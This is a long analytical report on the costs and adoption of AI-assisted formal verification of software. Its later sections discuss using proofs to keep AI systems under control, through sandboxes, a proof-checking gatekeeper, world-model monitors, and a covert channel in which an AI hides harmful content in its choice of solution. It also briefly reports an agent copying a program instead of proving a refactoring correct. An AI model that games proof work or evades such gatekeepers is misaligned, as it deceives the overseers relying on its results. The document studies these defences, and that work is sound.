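Even a flawless proof checker would confirm only a theorem about the environment model, not about the physical machine it describes. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that proofs in pure mathematics don't have this gap, because they don't have to describe a physical machine.

Suppose two memory cells, x and y, both contain 0. One processor core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. If every operation takes effect immediately and in order, the core that writes second must read a 1, so the two cores can't both read 0. A programmer could use this to let only one core at a time update a shared record, by allowing a core to proceed only if it reads 0. But many processors hold each write in a buffer before other cores can see it, so both cores can read 0 and update the record at the same time. A proof that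 assumes writes take effect immediately would be valid, but the program could still fail on the real chip, and the xv6 theorem has a similar limit.

Supporting a second type of processor can take as much proof as supporting the first. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine, about 6,500 lines of C, that translates programs into machine code as they run. The proof for RISC-V takes about 221,000 lines of Lean, and the proof for x86-64, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, takes about 264,000. Excluding lines generated by tools, the proofs are 164,000 and 252,000 lines. A firm selling the same product for both processors would have to pay for both proofs, though agents may be able to adapt one from the other.

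Formal models can be short. The one in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* has 2,629 lines, while the proofs about 454 graphics-processor instructions take 34,034 lines. But a proof checker can't catch mistakes in a model, so people look for them mainly by testing.

Keel, for example, is a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and inspects evidence that small programs are safe to load. *Keel* (2026) reports that the compiled code and the formal description of its language gave the same results on 1,891 sets of evidence, and on 16,770 more runs in which requests for memory failed at chosen points. Lean's developers ran similar tests for floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that most scientific software uses. Until August 2026, Lean treated these as a black box, so users could prove almost nothing about their values. The developers then wrote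 a model of them and compared it with real processors on a standard set of tests, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). Their new routine for reading decimal numbers passed more than five million tests.

Anyone can now reuse the floating-point model that Lean's developers built, as well as the official RISC-V description. A firm that builds on common processors can therefore expect to get most of its environment model for free. It would still have to model its own devices once per project, and again when it changes the hardware. A maker of medical equipment with unusual sensors would have far more to model than a company whose software runs on rented servers.

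### Why small changes break proofs

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, published in Embedded Computing Design, an engineer describes proving some memory operations correct in SPARK seven years ago. He knew that the proof would never need another look if the code never changed. Few firms have code like that, and he also knew that parts of the proof were brittle.

A proof often depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does. Suppose a function returns the last digit of a number by taking the remainder after division by 10. In Lean, its proof might replace the function's name with its definition and then apply a rule about remainders. If a programmer moves the calculation into a helper function, the program behaves as before. But the function's definition now contains a call to the helper instead of a remainder, so the rule doesn't apply and the proof fails.

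Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made 458 changes to small programs from the Verina benchmark, used Lean to confirm that each change preserved the program's behaviour, and reran the old proofs. The table gives the share of proofs that still worked.

| Change to the program | Proofs written by people | Proofs written by three AI models |
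|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse an "if" and swap its two branches | 67% | 88–100% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole calculation into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |

The AI-written proofs also did better than the human-written ones when Mandiga and Li compared them on the same programs. However, people had written the benchmark's proofs only to show that its tasks were solvable, not to survive changes.

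Most of the breaks were minor. When moving code into a helper function broke a proof in a way suitable for a simple repair, changing a single name fixed 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. But these programs were tiny, and those with human-written proofs were typically one line long. In a large system, hundreds of proofs may depend on the function that changed.

Automatic verifiers have a different weakness, in that trivial changes can break their proofs. They pass each proof obligation to a solver, which uses heuristics to choose which general facts to try. Those heuristics depend on the obligation's exact wording, so even renaming a variable can make a proof fail or run out of time. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that verified code stopped verifying after small, apparently unrelated edits. In Amazon's verified authorization engine, which decides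 who may access what, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

Updating Lean can break proofs even when the firm hasn't changed its own code. The August release that fixed several flaws in Lean's proof checker also changed how Lean compares types, so some existing proofs needed repairs. A firm that wants the latest protection against false proofs may therefore have to pay for maintenance on a schedule set by Lean's developers.

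### Repairs by agents

Agents are good at repairs that don't change the specification. At Opus 5.5's prices, each recorded repair to the xv6 proof would have cost about $37, if the repairs used tokens at the same rate as the rest of the project. A firm that needed one such repair a week would pay roughly $2,000 a year, and someone would have to spend a few minutes on each one.

Spiwack calls proof maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, and found agents effective at updating all the proofs affected by a change. When a proof needs a new lemma in another file, an agent will often add it there, while older automation just reports an error. But the agents also left him with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he didn't understand. When a proof took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was stuck or the proof was badly organised. One agent copied his entire program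 instead of proving that a reorganised version was correct. A cheaper model gave disastrous results, so a firm with proofs like these might need expensive models for every later repair.

Microsoft researchers report a smaller saving than some reported for new proofs. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) used agents to write verified data structures, move existing proofs to new frameworks, and translate unverified code into F*, a language designed for proofs. They estimate that three experts did in two weeks what would have taken about half a year by hand. If they mean half a year of one person's work, the saving in labour is about fourfold.

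*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that tests a verified compiler, then fixes the bugs it finds and updates the affected proofs without a person starting the repair. Someone would still need to review the fixes that change the formal definition of a language, because that definition is part of the specification.

A change takes much more work when it makes an invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a case in a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. The collector sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones, because programs discard most objects soon after creating them. The original proof assumed that no old object points to a younger one, which was true as long as programs couldn't modify objects after creating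 them. Once the collector had to support modification, an old object could point to a young one, and the collector might free the young object while it was still in use.

The new version keeps a list of every place where an old object points to a younger one. OpenAI's Codex proposed the matching invariant, that every such pointer is on the list, and Wang judged it the right one. He also rejected shortcuts that would have made the proof easier by weakening the theorem. Rocq accepted the main theorem after about a week. Two days later, an audit found the old assumption still in the specification of the C code, so the verified collector still excluded the programs the change was meant to support. Wang sent about a fifth of his 415 prompts in the last three days, which he spent on the audit, cleanup and merging.

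Codex was active for 59.3 hours, which would cost about $1,400 at the hourly token cost implied by the xv6 project. The working sessions covered 106.5 hours, so Wang's time would add at most $8,500 at the rate used earlier for seL4. The change would therefore cost up to $10,000, excluding the groundwork people had done before Codex joined. This is a rough figure from one expert's project, but it is more than 250 times the cost of a routine xv6 repair. A firm's maintenance costs therefore depend less on how often its code changes than on how often a change invalidates something the proof relied on.

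The need for maintenance also weakens de Moura's idea that a verified library is a permanent public good. The proof of an old version stays valid, but users need new versions that fix bugs or support new hardware. Someone has to pay for a new proof each time, and a volunteer maintainer may have no reason to.

### Computing time for large proofs

Every repaired proof has to go through the proof checker again, which usually costs very little. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, had 17.4 million lines when Alpöge released it. Sernau and collaborators produced a compact edition of 112,827 lines. Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, checked that edition in 3 hours and 47 minutes on eight cores of a desktop workstation. That time included compiling the libraries the proof depends on and running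 various proof checkers seven times in total. At five cents per core-hour, the check would cost about $1.50.

Software proofs can be similarly quick to check. *Keel* reports that all its proofs take less than six minutes on a 12-core machine. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which covers Ethereum programs, calls checking "not free, but it is routine". Its slowest file took 139 seconds to check on a 10-core machine, even though the proofs for one trading program, which is 11,293 bytes of code, run to 95,581 lines. A team can also avoid rechecking everything after each edit. SafeJIT's developers compile each code generator as a separate function, so after changing one, they mostly need to recheck only its proof. The RISC-V model takes about 45 minutes of processor time to compile, but Lean can reuse the result until the model changes.

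Costs rise sharply when a proof works through a huge number of cases. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two three-by-three grids of zeros and ones, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The computation took about 478,000 core-hours, or $24,000 at the same assumed price. It used Lean's fast mode, which was 100 to 1,000 times faster than having the proof checker evaluate each step. Checking every step that way would have cost millions of dollars. But using the fast mode means readers have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. That trust can be misplaced, since in a small test an outdated compiled library led Lean to accept a contradiction.

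A better proof can remove the need for that choice. The same work includes a second proof of the result in which the proof checker evaluates every step. For smaller calculations, a team can use the fast mode during development and the strict one for the final check. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) lets users switch between the two, though its largest strict checks still need hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory. A firm whose proof needed checks that large would notice the computing bill at every release, but most firms would spend far more on the engineer who reads the result than on computing.

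## Whether firms are adopting verification without being told to

A few organisations paid for formal verification long before AI could write proofs. Most limited their costs by proving either a simple property of a lot of code or a demanding property of a small amount of code.

British air traffic controllers have used a set of tools called iFACTS since 2011. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK code. Its developers discharged over 120,000 proof obligations, but only to show that the program never fails while running, for example by dividing by zero. They didn't prove that it predicts the paths of aircraft correctly. For some of its critical software, NVIDIA also proves key properties of what the programs do. SPARK's developers recommend a full specification only for the most critical programs. Some early projects weren't purely voluntary. One SPARK system, which helps helicopters operate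 safely from naval ships, followed a British defence standard.

Amazon and Microsoft picked components on which many other systems depend. Amazon's Cedar is a verified authorization engine, and Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind its Azure cloud service, according to *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*

Blockchain firms have a more direct motive, because a bug can move money that nobody can recover. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began in early 2025 with the parts it considered riskiest. One of them concerns fees. Monad accepts transactions before it executes them, so it has to judge whether a user can pay from a balance that is about three blocks old. If the user has spent the money since then, the transaction can't pay its fee and the whole chain stops. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency,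 in each account. If b is the user's last known balance, it accepts transactions only while

total pending fees < min(10, b),

and it cancels most other spending that would cut into the reserve.

Proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fee took four person-weeks in July 2025, or about $12,000 at the rate used earlier for seL4. The work exposed a flaw in the design before anyone had written the code. The design protected only the account that sent a transaction, but a transaction from Bob could empty Alice's account by running code that Alice had authorised. Category Labs thinks agents could now cut the work to less than a week. That might save $9,000, which hardly matters to a firm trying to prevent a fault that could halt its blockchain. Verification was already worth buying when people wrote the proofs, if the specification was short and the possible loss was very large.

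### Free proofs that few people wanted

Most of these adopters had a lot to lose if a single component with a stable interface failed, and they kept either the component or the property they proved small. Verified software can meet those conditions and still find few users. A Strange Attractor gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but most people kept using OpenSSL, which is unverified. Switching would have required no proof work, but they would have had to rewrite their applications because miTLS has a different interface. CompCert and seL4 are also still used mostly in a few safety-critical products. Firefox did adopt code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, though the style of the generated code was an obstacle.

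These cases suggest that few firms will adopt verified software if they have to replace working software to get it, even when the proof is free. Recent AI projects avoid this problem by proving properties of code that people already run. However, OSS-Verify's proofs cover versions compiled for RISC-V, while most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors.

Two security firms, Zellic and V12, are now building verification tools for x86 (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The job is harder partly because the usual Linux system library contains code tuned for each processor. The version of its text-comparison routine that the team had to verify has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the simpler library that OSS-Verify used. The team started in mid-September 2026 and published its first proof about a complete program six weeks later.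 The proof assumes one specific processor model, so the work is still far from something an ordinary firm could order.

### Signs of change since 2025

Interest in formal verification has grown. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, cites a large rise in Google searches for the subject over two years. Keles says AI has already made verification mainstream, citing a surge in start-ups and enthusiastic posts by the head of the web company Vercel and by developers of leading coding tools. However, searches and praise don't show that firms are using verification.

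Usage figures are scarce. One tool, lemmafit, makes coding agents prove the core logic of a web application in Dafny. It had 18 downloads a week in mid-2026, according to *lemmafit*, its page in Socket's software directory. Firms may be using other tools, but lemmafit was aimed at the ordinary web developers who would have to adopt verification for it to become mainstream. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, argues that perfect AI provers would change little unless such developers knew that verified code was possible and felt comfortable asking for it.

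The best figures on progress come from a contest to verify Rust's standard library, the basic code that almost every Rust program uses. Amazon and the Rust Foundation launched it in November 2024 with cash rewards. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), contributors spent the first year writing proofs and specifications mostly by hand, and growth in the specifications levelled off around October 2025. Amazon then built Autoharness, a tool that calls each function on symbols representing all possible inputs, so that an automatic verifier can check for errors such as reading outside an array.

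| Part of the library | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library | About 34,000 | 100% |
| Passed Autoharness's checks for certain errors | 11,970 | 35% |
| Verified against a full statement of what the function requires and guarantees | 989 | 3% |

Autoharness generates its tests mechanically from the compiler's internal version of the code, so this jump provides little evidence about AI that writes proofs. It does show that coverage can rise sharply when nobody has to write a specification. The 3% includes functions that people specified by hand. Autoharness also had to skip more than 9,600 functions that work on many types of data, and nobody has yet solved the contest's challenges on concurrent code.

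The contest found an incorrect result in one arithmetic operation and several mistakes in the documentation, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. That is good news for Rust's users, but a manager deciding whether to pay for similar work would see a large effort that found no serious bugs.

### Who is paying

When the messaging app Signal prepared its encryption for quantum computers, the verification firm Cryspen helped to prove properties of the new code. The proofs run automatically and warn engineers when a change breaks one. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that Signal's own engineers maintain and extend the proofs as part of their normal work, though the proofs cover only the core of the new code. This is strong evidence of voluntary adoption, because Signal keeps putting its own engineers' time into the proofs.

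Two much more ambitious efforts on the same app are weaker evidence of what users of verification will pay for. Runtime Verification notes that the Beneficial AI Foundation is funding a Lean proof of Signal's messaging software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced machine-code proofs that Google's agents produced. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that these proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

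The table separates several projects by who pays. The last column is an inference from each payer's position.

| Project | Who pays | What the payer probably gains |
|---|---|---|
| Monad's fee rule | The firm that develops the software | Fewer failures of its own product |
| Upkeep of Signal's encryption proofs | Signal | Fewer failures of its own product |
| Rust standard library contest | Amazon and the Rust Foundation | Safer code for Amazon and for other Rust users |
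| x86 verification tools | Zellic and V12 | A service to sell |
| Cryptographic libraries for Ethereum | Ethereum Foundation | Safer shared infrastructure |
| OSS-Verify | Anthropic and Theorem | Safer libraries and publicity for their technology |
| Machine-code proofs about Signal | Google | Publicity for its agents |

Only the first two are clear cases of an organisation paying to verify its own product, and both products are cryptographic or financial. Amazon is a mixed case, because it runs important services on Rust and gains directly from a safer library. Work paid for by AI companies can still protect many people, but a count of verified libraries would overstate demand if it included those whose maintainers never asked for a proof and might not pay to renew it.

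### Finding the bugs and stopping there

Firms may decide that it is worthwhile to formalize their software without finishing the proof. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who leads its coding tool, Claude Code, got 16 sets of fixes this way for the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. Some fixed bugs that depended on the timing of concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model keeps some of its value even without a full proof, because engineers can compare later versions of the program with it.

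A larger experiment on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, had a similar result. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, test each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and prove a property of it. In the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range. An agent could prove that if the function returns a number, that number is at least zero, but a function that always crashed would also satisfy this.

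Andrews and Zhang then had a second agent review every proof to check whether a broken version of the function could also pass. In one file, none of 142 functions passed the first review, but 135 had passed by the fifth. By November 2026 the project had accepted 4,071 functions, covering about 16% of the code. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory.

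The bug reports are useful now, but the proofs cover only a Lean copy of a small part of the program. Even if the copy were complete, someone would still have to prove that it matches the original C code. The Rust contest differs because Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors before verification begins. Firms with old C code therefore have more bugs to find and more reason to try formalization.

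Security auditors deliberately stop short of full verification. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that an audit usually lasts a few weeks, covers code that is still changing, and often starts without a complete specification. The firm uses Lean and other formal tools to look for cases where an expected property fails. Its auditors then trace each case back to the code, since some come from mistakes in the model. They also note what the model leaves out and review those parts by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes another partial use. A blockchain firm had Claude formalize the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptography that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

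Category Labs' experience helps explain why stopping before a proof is attractive. After the firm had proved its fee rule, a bug in the C++ code that implemented it crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed the bug when reviewing the code, but found it when given a formal specification and explicitly asked for a counterexample. Agents asked to prove a false theorem sometimes worked for days without noticing it was false. The firm therefore writes the specification, asks for counterexamples, fixes what they reveal, and attempts a proof only when no more turn up. These were only a few trials, but they suggest that much of the benefit of verification comes from the steps before the proof.

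Category Labs still finishes its proofs and now aims to verify all the software that executes Monad's transactions. It has far more to lose from one remaining bug than most firms.

### Cheaper ways to get most of the benefit

AI is also making the alternatives to proof cheaper. Trail of Bits asked an OpenAI model to find dangerous bugs in zlib. In one day the model built fuzzers covering a dozen entry points, which Trail of Bits says would have taken a skilled researcher weeks (*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*). It found several bugs even though OSS-Fuzz already tests the library. Fuzzers are also cheap to run. The 19-hour attack on lean-zip cost about $15 in computing, while the central estimate for one OSS-Verify proof is $16,600. The $15 excludes the agent's tokens, but including them would be unlikely to close the gap.

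Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers free periodic scans by the company's strongest models to established open-source projects that matter for security. Anthropic had reviewed more than 6,000 vulnerability reports by October 2026. A maintainer who gets free bug reports has less reason to pay for a proof, and may already have more reports than they have time to handle.

Property-based testing is the closest substitute for proof, because it also uses a specification. A programmer states a property, and the computer tests it on many generated inputs instead of individually listed examples. The payroll company could generate a million payslips and check that take-home pay plus deductions always equals gross pay. This would probably take minutes and catch most arithmetic mistakes. It could also lead to proof later, since a company that already has a specification from testing would only have to pay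 for the proof and its upkeep.

Keles points out another commercial advantage of bug reports, which is that a customer or manager can rerun the failing example and see the problem. To judge a proof, they have to understand the specification and the model behind it.

A firm deciding whether to finish a proof should count only the losses that cheaper methods would not prevent. Suppose bugs in a product would cost its maker $100,000. Writing a specification and searching for counterexamples costs $15,000 and prevents $80,000 of that loss. Completing the proof costs another $25,000 and prevents the remaining $20,000. Doing both steps saves the firm $60,000 after costs, which is $5,000 less than it would save by stopping after the first.

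The firm in the example bears the whole loss and still doesn't want the proof, so this obstacle is different from the losses to others that justify a mandate.

### When attackers get the same tools

Completing the proof becomes more valuable if attackers get better at finding the remaining bugs. In the example, if they doubled the remaining loss to $40,000, completing the proof would gain the firm $15,000. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that standard defences are no longer enough. Trail of Bits warns that unskilled attackers can now run fuzzing campaigns that used to require an expert.

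Axiom, a blockchain company (not the firm of the same name that formalized the classification of finite simple groups), explains its approach to verification by citing a flaw in Orchard, a system for private payments. The flaw went live in 2022 and, by Axiom's account, survived four years of testing and audits before a researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models, which an attacker might have used to find it first.

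Defenders can search with the same models, of course, and fix what they find. Whether that is enough depends on how many bugs are left. Category Labs describes a way to estimate this, borrowed from biologists who count frogs in a pond by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. If one search finds n₁ bugs, a second finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly

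N = n₁·n₂ / m.

Suppose two searches find 100 and 80 bugs, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 400. The searches have found 160 different bugs, so about 240 remain. This assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to find the easiest bugs, they will overlap more and the true total will be higher than 400. A large remainder makes proof more valuable, because another search would probably leave plenty of bugs for an attacker to find.

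Nethermind, which sells verification, puts total blockchain losses in 2025 at around $3.5 billion. If 15% to 20% of that came from faults in code, those faults cost between $525 million and $700 million. Nethermind thinks the whole industry almost certainly spends less than $100 million a year on verification. This comparison doesn't show how much loss extra spending would prevent, and the theft from Balancer, which was partly verified, would alone account for about a fifth of the code losses.

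The firms that write the code also don't bear all of these losses, because much of the money in a trading protocol belongs to its users. When attackers steal it, the developers lose customers and reputation, which gives them a stronger incentive to verify their code than most software firms have, but a weaker one than if they bore the whole loss.

So far, much of the response to AI-driven attacks has gone into handling bug reports. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help open-source maintainers sort and fix the reports they now receive, according to the Atlantic Council. That would pay for about 750 proofs like those in OSS-Verify, at $16,600 each. Maintainers have good reason to deal with known bugs first, but this means that AI-driven attacks, which make proof more valuable, also create urgent work that competes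 with it for money and attention.

### What would confirm the prediction

In December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to fully automate proof writing within a few years, so the end of 2028 is a fair time to first judge whether adoption is following. The clearest early test will come in October 2027, a year after OSS-Verify. If many of the 123 libraries have valid proofs for their current versions by then, and maintainers or the firms that use the libraries are paying to update the proofs, the project will have created lasting demand. If the proofs cover only the 2026 versions, it will have been mainly a demonstration.

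Researchers could measure adoption more broadly by counting the projects in public code repositories that automatically reject a change when it breaks a proof, leaving out mathematics, teaching, research on verification and work funded by outsiders. Security auditors could report how many clients buy a complete proof after a search for bugs. Surveys should include questions about what firms proved and who paid, since "uses formal methods" could describe anything from a week with a bug-finding tool to a verified product.

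The prediction would look right if, by the end of 2028, ordinary business software firms regularly paid to prove their own code correct and keep those proofs up to date. It would look wrong if proofs had become much cheaper but almost all paying users were still in cryptography, blockchains and safety-critical industries. Widespread proofs that shared libraries never crash would support it only partly, particularly if AI companies were still paying for them.

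From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will make voluntary adoption harder to identify, because manufacturers selling in the European Union may use proofs to help show that they comply. The best evidence of voluntary adoption will then come from software that companies write for their own use, such as an in-house payroll system, which they don't have to justify to a product regulator.

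## Whether cheap proof reaches AI systems themselves

A company that advertises "verified AI" could mean three things. It might have verified ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that limits which files and networks the model can reach. It might have built a gatekeeper, which lets the model act only if the model supplies a proof that the action is safe. Or it might have proved something about the trained network itself. Cheap proof helps a lot with a sandbox, less with a gatekeeper, and very little with a large network.

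| What the company verifies | What automated proof removes | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software around the model | Most of the proof writing and routine repairs | The specification, a model of the hardware, and an audit |
| Each action, through a gatekeeper | Writing a proof for each action | A model of the world the action affects, a definition of harm, and an audit of both |
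| The trained network | Part of the search for a proof, if the network is small | A precise statement of good behaviour, and often a simpler network |

The evidence from ordinary software applies directly to sandboxes, access control and operating systems. The xv6 proof, for example, holds for any program running on the kernel, whether a person or a model controls it. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, cites a DARPA project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood expert attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

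But a sandbox can't check how a model uses its permissions. If the payroll company lets an agent send payments, a verified sandbox could keep the agent away from every other file and network, and the agent could still pay the wrong person. Preventing that would take a gatekeeper or a better model.

### How a gatekeeper would work

Steve Omohundro describes the design in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A language model can run any computation, but it must deliver both a solution and a proof that the solution meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little time or compute, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof passes. The idea extends proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

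Dalrymple and colleagues divide the design into three parts. A world model predicts what could happen as a result of an action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the action meets the specification according to the world model. For some things, such as how a particular person will behave, nobody can justify a single probability, so the world model may be a whole set M of models. If a is the proposed action and ε the highest acceptable risk, the verifier has to establish that

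for every model m in M, the probability of harm after a, according to m, is at most ε.

Automated proof makes this statement cheaper to establish. It can't show that any model in M resembles the real world, or that the definition of "harm" covers what people care about.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, so a system proven safe for n steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, even if the proof is perfect. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and then verify it again. This takes more proofs, but the world model doesn't need to be as accurate.

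A gatekeeper therefore depends on cheap proof even more than ordinary software does, because it may need a new proof for every action rather than only when code changes. At the $16,600 estimated for an OSS-Verify proof, approving 1,000 actions a day would cost $16.6 million a day. Proofs about single actions should often be much shorter, and if each cost a dollar, the total would be $1,000 a day.

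Cheap proof could also help against an AI that hides something harmful in its choice among several acceptable solutions. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one possible. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. However, few commercial tasks have exactly one right answer, and a commenter on her post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can convey.

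### A DNA synthesizer that makes nothing harmful

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to match a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. *Provably safe systems* describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the machines require a proof of safety.

Proving that the machine obeys its instructions is ordinary software and hardware verification. The hard part is specifying what the instructions should be. "Make no sequence that could harm people" requires a formal account of how any sequence could affect a human body, even after someone combines it with other material. Biologists have no such account, and Hatfield-Dodds points out that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*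 (2024) that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. He says they assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and that the gatekeeper would refuse everything else. That rule is easy to specify, but it is much narrower than the paper's wording, which also requires AI-generated designs to be "provably safe for humans". It would also severely restrict research. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, so a board could approve only a tiny fraction of the harmless ones in advance.

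Ammann proposes a rule between these extremes. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would pair each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, that would mean running 30,000 small simulations instead of simulating a whole body. The rule is deliberately too strict and would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

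| Rule for the machine | What someone must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing that could harm people | A formal account of harm to the human body | Nobody can write it |
| Make only approved sequences | A list from a biosafety board | Blocks almost all new research until the board approves it |
| Refuse certain known pathogens | A list of pathogens | Allows dangerous sequences that aren't on the list |
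| Refuse anything that might enter human cells | A reliable model of how proteins interact | Blocks some therapies and doesn't cover poisons |

The two rules based on lists are the most practical, and they need very little new mathematics. The machine only has to look up each sequence, so its makers could verify the lookup program once instead of requiring a new proof for every order. The gatekeeper is then ordinary verified access control, and the evidence about cheap proof applies to it. The other two rules depend on biological knowledge, which a proof can only take as a premise.

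Besides their narrow rule about certain pathogens, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is a strong argument against this second proposal, but it does little to undermine the narrow rule.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Dickson also objects more generally that a proof covers only a simplified picture of the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

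Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might give only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature. This works when a loose limit is enough to show that an action is safe. But a model that rules nothing out is also true, and a gatekeeper that relied on it would have to block every action. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build a model loose enough to be true but precise enough for the gatekeeper to allow useful actions. In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible".

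Ammann's example of a successful simplification only partly supports her argument. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat. The team approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, not that they can support a guarantee.

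She would therefore add a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A monitor would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. But someone would then have to pay for the monitor and the backup as well as the proof.

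Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, so they disagree mainly about the world model. Dickson sees little sign that AI will soon transform modelling and specification, and thinks help from a superintelligent AI would come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model, extract hypotheses from scientific papers and find counterexamples that reveal gaps. She doesn't want to automate the work completely. The AI could introduce errors, by accident or deliberately, so people would still have to audit the result.

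Her forecast about drafting looks more plausible now than when she made it, because agents already draft specifications for ordinary software well. But software is unusually easy to model, since an agent can run it thousands of times and compare the results, and nobody can test a new virus on people that way. AI can organise what biologists already know, but the missing facts have to come from experiments, and automating proofs doesn't speed those up.

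The audit would also be harder than for software. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that resists tampering. Both would add to the cost of each machine, while a software firm can just compare two copies of a file.

### Where the two sides agree

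Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for property-based testing, and is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software. But he says this doesn't replace work on the safety of AI systems. Explicit programs can't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using learned models. He also argues that restricting AI to answering questions doesn't help, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

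Omohundro thinks an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns proved solutions could solve any problem people want solved. That depends on people being able to state their problems formally, which the payroll company would find hard even for its overtime rule. He also argues that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the system's weaknesses. If so, that is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't make the proof easier to produce.

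Ammann concedes that the three-part design is unsuitable for chatbots, but considers it suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates use closed systems like these to argue that the design is feasible, but justify its importance by the dangers of general AI. He called the design "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this criticism unfair, since the proposal was less than a year old and researchers had promised no major results by then.

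### Proofs about the network itself

A small example shows why proofs about networks are hard. Suppose a network takes two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

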